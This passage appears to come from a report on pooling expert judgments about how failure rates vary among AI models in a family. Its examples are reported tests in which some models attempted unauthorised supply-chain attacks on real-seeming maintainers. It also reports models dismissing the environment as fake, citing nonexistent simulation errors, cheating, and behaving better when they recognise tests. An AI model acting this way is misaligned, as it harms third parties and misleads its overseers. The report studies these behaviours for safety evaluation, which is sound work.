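Small changes to a test can alter one model's failure rate by more than the difference between two models. Souly and colleagues reran the ten worst scenarios after adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Astra's attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a drop of 2.5 in log-odds, more than the gap of 1.8 between Astra and Sol. An analyst who compared Astra's rate with the added sentence to Sol's rate without it would conclude that Astra was less prone to attack.

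A feature of the test can also affect only one model. Whenever a model asked its operator a question, the software replied "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". On the ten worst scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, and in 44% of runs its reasoning treated the reply as consent. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If the reply had been "No", Astra's failure rate would probably have been lower and the other two models' rates would have been the same.

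The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, but it created a fake identity, an earlier step in the attack, in 27%. Järviniemi and colleagues think that many of its runs ended between the two steps because the model's working memory was full. For this model, the choice of step changes the log-odds of failure by 1.4.

OpenAI's own results put Astra and Sol in the opposite order from AISI's. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. These claims may be compatible with AISI's. AISI wrote scenarios resembling a known incident and switched off the filters that block dangerous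 hacking, and in most of those runs Astra described the environment as fake in its reasoning. But a panel that saw only one of the two results would be confident about which model was safer, and would be wrong about the other test.

The analyst can express this as a second kind of spread. Let ω be the standard deviation of the part of a model's log-odds that is specific to one test. The spread among models on a single test is then √(τ² + ω²), and more runs of that test cannot separate τ from ω. If τ is 1 and ω is 2, the spread on a single test is about 2.2. That figure is right for predicting how the next model will do on the same test, but it greatly overstates how much models differ in general. Measuring τ and ω separately requires running several models on several tests, ideally with the same definition of failure.

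An experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues suggests that ω is large. They restarted the July incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications to its notes that the target was a real person on the real internet. They ran this 225 times with each of ten models, and the models continued the attack in 42% of the runs. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were among the models that often continued, although in the 100 scenarios GPT-5.5 never attacked and Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs. Perhaps models are more likely to continue an attack than to start one. The experiment also counted preparation for an attack as a failure, while the 60% and 32% in the table exclude it.

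A panel can't avoid these problems by asking the models what they would do. With all 16 clarifications in its notes, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, yet when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, similarly reports that when models were asked afterwards about actions that broke the rules, they described them as wrong less than half the time.

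That analysis used an automated monitor to search transcripts for cheating, which AISI defines as going outside the scope of a task or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 12.6%. AISI treats its rates as lower limits because the monitor misses some cases. If the monitor misses the same fraction for every model and failures are rare, every log-odds value shifts by nearly the same amount, so τ hardly changes. If it misses a larger fraction for some models, perhaps because those models write down less of their reasoning, the errors will look like real spread.

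### Trend across generations

The OpenAI models in the table attacked in 0%, 7% and 32% of runs, in order of release. If we treat these rates as three draws from one group, their standard deviation is about 3.2 on the log-odds scale. If we treat them as points on a rising line, they deviate from the line by only about 1.0, and chance variation in GPT-5.5's 0% could explain all of that. For the next model, the group average suggests a failure rate of about 3%, while the line suggests 94%.

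Anthropic's models show that the line can predict badly. The rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and a line through those two points predicts 96% for the next model. The next model in the table, Opus 5, attacked in 1% of runs, and the two after it attacked even less often.

Failure rates could plausibly rise with capability because an attack on a software project takes skill. A model that can't get past the check for human users when it opens an account, for example, can't finish the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited such obstacles in their reasoning when they gave up, whereas the other five models mostly cited the scope of the task or the harm. So a rate of zero can mean that a model is unable to attack, and its successor may be able to. Skill can change very quickly from one generation to the next. Mathur reports in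 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol never completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack, while Astra completed it in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

Other failures need much less skill, such as searching the internet for the answer to a puzzle, which AISI lists among the common forms of cheating. AISI found that the rate of cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with capability across developers. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to align the model with its developer's intentions, substantially affect the rate. If that is right, a panel should expect a trend with capability for failures that demand skill and mostly irregular differences between models for other failures.

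Anthropic's rates may have fallen because the newer models behave better or because they are better at recognising a test, and this test can't separate the two. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. If the newer models behave well only when they recognise a test, their failure rates in ordinary use could be close to those of the older ones, and the measured spread would mostly reflect differences in how often the models recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

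Awareness may have had the reverse effect on Astra. A model that treats its surroundings as fake has less reason to hold back, and Astra's reasoning sometimes justified attacks this way. But Souly and colleagues also found Astra citing nonexistent errors in the simulation. In one run it dismissed a 64-character code as synthetic because it had counted 63 characters. The claim that nothing was real may therefore sometimes have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause, and the attacks broke the rules of the task either way.

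Pumps in service at the same time can be analyzed in any order, but the order of models in a line matters if their failure rates follow a trend. An analyst who ignores a real trend will overstate τ. If she removes a trend that isn't real, she will understate τ, because a line fitted to three points will pass fairly close to them. With three to five models in a line, she can't tell from the data which mistake she is making.

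### Shared mistakes and shared ancestry

The evidence that related models resemble one another is much stronger for wrong answers than for misbehaviour. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed 97% of the time. One was a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other was a vision model derived from a related model.

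In larger collections of models, including one of 349, pairs agreed more if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. In one regression, sharing an architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers had little in common. Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer keys, on which good models would agree.

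Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used patterns of wrong answers to sort models into a taxonomy. When a developer doesn't disclose the earlier models, data and training methods behind a model, an analyst could use such a taxonomy to decide which models to group together before asking experts how much their failure rates differ.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't imply a small τ. One model could fail on 5% of questions and another on 40%, with both giving the same wrong answer whenever both fail. Their agreement would be perfect, but their log-odds of failure would differ by 2.5. Two models could also have identical failure rates of 20% and never give the same wrong answer. Studies of shared errors support treating a family of models as a group, but they don't measure the spread of failure rates within it.

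Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had attack rates of 60% and 0.3%, which is a reason not to assume that related models misbehave at similar rates. Their names suggest that they are closely related, although AISI had no details of how Anthropic trained either of them. One possible explanation is that a model acquires most of its factual errors in early training, which a developer may reuse for several releases, while its willingness to break rules depends more on the later stages, which the developer can change in every release. If so, rates of misbehaviour could vary widely even among models with the same base.

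Vulnerability to other people's attacks seems to vary less. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, trying to make them leak data or break their own policies. Success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% across models. If those are the lowest and highest rates among all 22 models, their log-odds differ by 1.55. Since 22 draws from a normal distribution span 3.82 standard deviations on average, τ would then be about 0.4 and R about 5. With tens of thousands of attacks per model, chance has almost no effect on this estimate.

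Attackers may have narrowed the range of failure rates by trying harder against the tougher models, and participants did not all send the same attacks. The similarity between models still looks partly real, because attacks often transferred from one to another. A single prompt succeeded 58% of the time against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developer also mattered in the competition, where Anthropic's Claude models, including a small, older one, were the most robust. In AISI's scenarios, however, Anthropic's models had both the highest attack rate and one of the lowest.

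Measured values of τ for AI models therefore range from about 0.4, when outsiders try to trick the models, to about 3, when the models break out of a difficult task unprompted. A panel that had seen only the competition would rely heavily on data from older models, while one that had seen only AISI's scenarios would barely use it.

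## An elicitation for a family of AI models, step by step

The measured spread between AI models depends heavily on the test, so an elicitation has to begin by specifying the test. In the fictional case below, a developer is about to release the fourth model in a family, and a testing team wants to know how often it will attack systems it has no permission to touch. The team has long records for older models from this developer and five others, but it can do only 100 runs on the new one.

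### What AI risk studies have asked experts

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has come closest to this kind of exercise. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) linked one benchmark to one quantity in a model of cyber risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

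Human experts made the estimates for one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert assumed that criminals had an AI model able to solve a particular hacking task, then estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage would follow. With ten quantities and five tasks per benchmark, each person made 50 estimates. For each one, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values and said how confident they were that the truth lay between them. The experts worked alone, discussed their answers online and then revised them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine took part.

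Some of the nine experts seem to have judged their own uncertainty much better than others. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's ought to be less sure of them, so Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between her best guesses and the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a figure only a third as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

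The method assigns the same risk to any two models that solve the same tasks, so it in effect sets τ to zero among models with equal scores. The ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about what criminals could do with a model of a given skill level, not differences between models.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) covers a different quantity, the probability that a claim in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) is true. One such claim is that the developer will take the system offline within a day if the main safety claim turns out to be false. The paper proposes estimating these probabilities with a Delphi procedure that uses copies of a language model as the experts. None of these studies elicited judgments about how much failure rates vary among AI models, so the steps below adapt the methods for pumps and clinical trials.

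Language models are cheap to consult, and Murray and colleagues also tried one as an expert, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different expert personas. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The five personas also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, which is a bad sign for judging spread because the main worry is that experts will think the units too similar. In the safety-case procedure, the analyst can set how much the answers vary by adjusting a parameter called temperature. A language model on this panel would also be judging a population that includes itself and its competitors.

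### How forecasts of model behaviour have fared

Researchers don't seem to be good at predicting how their own experiments will turn out. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one about to run the experiment, predicted the results of each of six AI safety experiments, and did so poorly.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI forecasters could predict if training a given model on a given dataset would make it noticeably worse in a given way. The study gave 17 models further training on 32 small datasets, some containing a narrow flaw such as flattering business advice, and then measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Frontier models did little better than guessing. Seventeen of them scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance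 and 1 is a perfect ranking, and models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

Three frontier models made better forecasts when they could see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data. Their scores rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from seeing the first weaker model, and there was little or none after about seven. This suggests that a panel will do better with a table of related models' results than with its intuitions about training. The result may not hold for human experts, whom Chen and colleagues didn't test.

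In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. Before a release, they took recent conversations between users and the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecasts generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2.

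Williams and colleagues compared this method with a much simpler one, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as in the previous release (complete pooling with one sibling). For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on 3 of the other 9.

These counts also give a rough value for the spread within a family. Suppose the changes in the 20 categories follow a normal distribution on the log scale, centred on no change. If 9 of the 20 are smaller than a factor of 1.5, the standard deviation of a change is 0.68. Dividing by √2, as for any pair of models, gives a τ of 0.48 and an R of about 6.5. These values are probably a little high for the models themselves, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week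 within one release than they changed at the next. The values also come from a single pair of models in ordinary chats, and provide no evidence about models that try to break out of a hacking exercise.

### Step 1: fix the behaviour, the test and the unit

The team writes down what counts as a failure, such as "the model tries to deliver malicious code to any project that isn't on the list of permitted targets". The team also fixes the instructions, any automatic replies, whether safety filters are on, and how many times each scenario runs. These details can matter more than the choice of model, as AISI found when it added one sentence to its instructions. The panel then judges the spread in failure rates on that test alone.

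Next the team chooses the unit. A release is usually the right one, because it is what people will use. A developer may also save hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints saved a day apart are almost the same model, so a panel that counts them as separate units will report a tiny τ that gives no information about the next release.

The fictional team also needs a rule for grouping releases into families. It puts two releases in one family if they share a base model (the product of the long first stage of training, before the developer shapes the model's behaviour). Outsiders often don't know which base model a release uses, so they may have to group releases by name or by similar patterns of wrong answers, and they should record which method they used. The population in this example is every release in the past year from six named developers.

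### Step 2: choose the experts

SaferAI's experience suggests inviting about five people for every one needed, so a panel of six would take about 30 invitations. The best candidates are testers who have run the same test on several developers' models, because they have seen how models differ under the same conditions. A researcher who trains models can say which changes in training tend to alter behaviour, and a statistician will notice when differences are due only to chance.

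Developers' staff know things that nobody else does, but they have a stake in the answer, and the answer that favors them can change. If the previous model behaved well, its developer gains from a small within-family spread, because the new model then inherits a good record. After an embarrassing incident, the same developer gains from a large spread.

One solution is to let staff present evidence and write down private judgments, but have the rest of the panel agree on the final distribution without them. The facilitator can then average the private judgments with and without the staff's. If the difference would change the decision about the new model, the team reports both averages. Staff of competing companies also can't discuss unreleased training methods in front of one another, so the facilitator may have to interview them separately and pass on only what they agree to share.

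### Step 3: build the dossier

The dossier lists every model tested in this way, with its developer, family, number of runs and number of failures. It should say how many separate scenarios the runs came from, whether a model's reasoning suggested that it had recognised the test, and what changed in training between successive releases, as far as anyone will disclose it. Results from other tests belong in a separate table, with their definitions of failure.

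Testers without access to a company's logs can still gather some evidence by running several models on the same realistic conversations and comparing their failure rates. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### Step 4: elicit a spread at each level

The panel first agrees on the typical failure rate for the whole population, here 2%. It then judges how much failure rates vary among models in a family, among one developer's families, and among developers. It starts with models in a family because experts have seen those differences most often.

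The facilitator asks about the gap between the best and worst of the units that exist, and uses the divisor for that number of units. There are only six developers, for example, so it would be odd to ask for percentiles of a large population of them. For each level, the table shows the gap that corresponds to the value of R in the worked example.

| Level | Units the expert pictures | Ratio of the highest odds of failure to the lowest | Divisor for the log of the ratio | τ | R |
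|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Six developers, each represented by its average | 9 | 2.53 | 0.87 | 30 |
| Families of one developer | Three families, each represented by its average | 2.7 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 10 |
| Models in one family | Four releases | 2.1 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 4 |

Each expert gives a median, quartiles and a plausible range for every ratio, as for pumps. For one behaviour, each expert judges about 14 quantities: one typical rate, three spreads and perhaps ten seed questions. Murray and colleagues found that eliciting 50 quantities per person over two rounds took weeks or months.

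Experts can easily count the same differences twice. An expert asked about developers will probably picture each one's best-known model, and those six models differ for all three reasons at once. If the values of R in the table are right, the highest and lowest failure rates she pictures will differ by a factor of about 16 instead of 9, and the analyst will calculate an R of 76 for developers alone. So the facilitator should ask about each developer's average, and afterwards read back what the three answers imply together.

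On the log-odds scale, the variances at the three levels add. In the example they are 0.753 for developers, 0.345 for families and 0.125 for models. The total is 1.223, which gives an R of 76 for all the models in the population. An expert who finds a 76-fold range absurd has to lower at least one of her answers.

The variances also determine how much we can learn about one model from another. Two models in the same family share the developer's part and the family's part, so their log-odds have a correlation of (0.753 + 0.345) / 1.223, or 0.90. Models from different families of the same developer share only the developer's part, so their correlation is 0.62.

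Suppose the analyst knows the mean for the whole group and has measured one sibling of the new model very precisely. The remaining variance is 1.223 × (1 − 0.90²), which is 0.237 if the correlation is not rounded, and its square root is 0.487. The 95% range for the new model's odds of failure therefore spans a factor of exp(3.92 × 0.487), or about 7. If the within-family R is really 10, the correlation between siblings is 0.76 and the factor is 21. The next table gives the factor for other cases.

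| What the analyst has measured well, besides the group's mean | Within-family R = 4 | Within-family R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 111 |
| One model from another family of the same developer | 30 | 56 |
| One sibling | 7 | 21 |
| Three siblings | 5 | 14 |
| A very large number of siblings | 4 | 10 |

The range can never be narrower than the within-family R, however many siblings the team tests. The developers' R hardly matters once the team has tested a sibling. Raising it from 30 to 100 changes the factor only from 6.8 to 6.9. A panel short of time should therefore spend most of it on the spread within a family.

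These values of R are only illustrative, and AISI's test of supply chain attacks suggests they are too small for that behaviour. The typical odds in that test were about 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 7% of runs. If Sol and GPT-6 Astra count as members of different OpenAI families, the example's spreads would have given Astra a 95% range from about 1% to 23%, but it attacked in 32% of runs.

### Step 5: score and correct the answers

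Seed questions are easier to find for AI models than for pumps, because somebody can run the tests. Chen and colleagues have released their data, which include how often each of their 17 models chose the misaligned answer before any extra training, based on 4,000 answers per model for each kind of misbehaviour. The models come from five developers, with seven from Alibaba's Qwen series and five from OpenAI, so an analyst could derive seed questions for more than one level.

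The sixteen seeds, one for each kind of misbehaviour, are not independent, because the same 17 models appear in all of them. If the Qwen models are unusually alike in one, they may be unusually alike in most. The analyst should therefore score the panel as though it had answered fewer questions, as Cooke and Slijkhuis did with their water levels. Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for what a model does when it has tools and a goal, as Chen and colleagues say, so a panel that does well on these seeds may still misjudge the spread in attacks.

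With so few independent seeds, it is safer to weight the experts equally and use the seeds to check whether the whole panel understates spread. If it does, the analyst multiplies τ by the correction factor k. Each level needs its own k because experts who understate differences between siblings may well overstate differences between companies, which they know partly by reputation.

### Step 6: pool

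The analyst now fits a three-level model to all the records at once, using the panel's distributions as priors for the three values of τ. The calculation below holds the τ values fixed so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

The typical rate is 2%, and a sibling has failed in 10% of a large number of runs. If the within-family R is 4, the estimate for the new model is 90% of the way from 2% to 10% on the log-odds scale, or 8.5%, with a 95% range from 3.5% to 20%. If R is 10, the estimate is 6.9% and the range is 1.6% to 25%. The team then makes its 100 runs and sees 4 failures. The estimate falls to about 6% if R is 4 and about 5% if R is 10.

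A sibling differs from the new model by an unknown amount, so its record, however long, is worth only a limited number of the new model's own runs. In this example, the record is worth about 54 runs if R is 4 and about 26 if R is 10. A team that can do 500 runs of the new model gains little from pooling and hardly needs a panel.

Pooling is more useful when failures are rare. If the expected rate is 1 in 1,000, data from the same sibling is as informative as about 4,200 runs of the new model, or 1,600 if R is 10. Few teams can run thousands of long simulated attacks. Pooling is the only option when there is no model to test yet, such as when a developer is deciding whether to train one.

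The estimate can also be wrong if failure rates trend up or down across releases, because the three-level model doesn't account for the order of releases. Before pooling, the facilitator should ask the panel for the probability that the new model's failure rate will be higher than its predecessor's. If the answer is far from one half, the analyst should raise or lower the estimate accordingly.

### Step 7: stop pooling

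The team writes down the conditions for stopping before it sees any results. Otherwise, a developer could drop the family's record whenever it was unwelcome. Four conditions seem reasonable.

1. The new model's record is too surprising. The team calculates the probability of a record at least as extreme under the family's prior and stops if it is below 1 in 100. In the example, no failures in 100 runs would have a probability of about 1 in 300, and 30 or more failures about 1 in 400.
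2. The developer has changed the base model or the main training method. The new model then starts a new family and borrows only from the developer's other families, which widens the range from a factor of 7 to a factor of 30.
3. The test has changed. Records from the old version no longer count as the same quantity.
4. The panel's judgment has expired. The panel sets the date itself, or a number of releases.

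AISI's results for two Anthropic models show how quickly the first condition can apply. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs. Using a typical rate of 3% and a within-family R of 4, an analyst would have expected Mythos 5.1 to attack in about half of its runs, with a range from 28% to 72%. Under that forecast, ten runs without an attack would have had a probability of about 1 in 200, low enough to stop. In fact, Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs.

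When the record is surprisingly good, the team should check whether the model had recognised the test before it accepts the lower rate.

### The Code of Practice's yes-or-no rule

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already includes a simpler kind of borrowing. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

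To serve as a reference, the older model must either have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, which the Code assumes if the model is the developer's own, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies under three conditions.

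1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their tendencies and safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

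A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

In this report's terms, the pooling weight is either 1 or 0, so a new model that qualifies inherits the reference model's verdict in full, and one that doesn't gets the full assessment. A graded approach would depend on how different two models in the family are likely to be. If the within-family R is 4, there is an 8% chance that the new model's odds of failure are more than twice the reference model's, ignoring evidence from the rest of the group. If R is 10, the chance is 20%. Whether 8% or 20% is acceptable depends on the harm, and a regulator could set a limit.

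A developer can apply the yes-or-no rule without a panel, and an official can check it. The second condition also allows borrowing only when the new model is no more capable, which removes one likely cause of higher failure rates. But AISI found that cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, and a skill benchmark won't show whether one model breaks rules more readily than another. Only the third condition covers that, and it depends on what the developer knows before anyone outside has tested the model. The exemption for models that were on the market before the chapter came out is even weaker, because it doesn't require anyone to have assessed them.

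The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but does not specify how wide. An elicited spread could be used to set the margin. For 95% confidence that a new model's odds of failure are below some limit, the reference model's odds must be below that limit by a factor of at least 2.3 if R is 4, or 3.9 if R is 10. With a limit of 1%, the reference model's odds could be no more than about 0.44% or 0.26%, respectively. A panel could set this margin once for a given family and behaviour, and developers could keep the simple rule.

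The Code also gives a developer six months to find another reference model, or to complete the assessment it skipped, if the reference turns out to be unsafe. OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, so several models could depend on an unsafe reference before the six months end. With graded pooling, the estimates for all the siblings would rise as soon as the analyst entered the new data. If the sibling in the earlier example had looked typical at 2% and later turned out to fail in 10% of runs, the estimate for the new model would rise from 2% to 8.5%.

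### Objections

Few people can judge these spreads. Most experts know either one developer's models from the inside or many developers' models from published results, and those who rely on the same published results will make the same mistakes. A small panel is less of a problem for the within-family spread, which matters most, because an expert needs to know only a few families to judge it. Even a panel that agrees only on the largest plausible R provides most of the benefit, as Ren and colleagues found with clinical trials. But if the experts share a wrong belief, such as that models from careful companies are all alike, neither discussion nor equal weighting will correct it. The seeds might correct it if they include a family that turned out to vary a lot.

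A developer may also replace a model before an exercise as long as SaferAI's has finished. An elicited failure rate for that model would then be useless, but a spread may last longer because it describes how much releases tend to differ from one another. The team can also update the spread with each release it tests, so the panel needs to meet again only when one of the stopping conditions applies. Nobody has shown that these spreads are stable, though. The spread for a behaviour could shrink within a year if developers learn to control it, or grow just as quickly if they adopt a new kind of training.

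The hardest objection to answer is that a new training method may end the resemblance between siblings altogether. Chen and colleagues broke down the variation in whether further training made a model misbehave. The kind of misbehaviour accounted for 8%, the training data for 33% and the model for 19%. The other 40% came from particular combinations of model and data, although some of that is noise. So the same new data can make one model misbehave and leave another unchanged, and a family's record under the old training may be a poor guide to how its next member will respond to the new.

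Under this procedure, a model whose training has changed in a major way starts a new family and borrows information only from its developer's other families. This is better than ignoring the change, but it assumes that a developer's families resemble one another, and the results from AISI's eight models showed no sign of this. For attacks of that kind, the appropriate prior after a major change in training may be close to the vague one an analyst would use without a panel. The rule also works only if the team hears about the change. If a developer changes its training without saying so, outsiders have to rely on the first stopping condition, which requires runs of the new model. For a rare failure, it may take thousands of runs before any result looks surprising.
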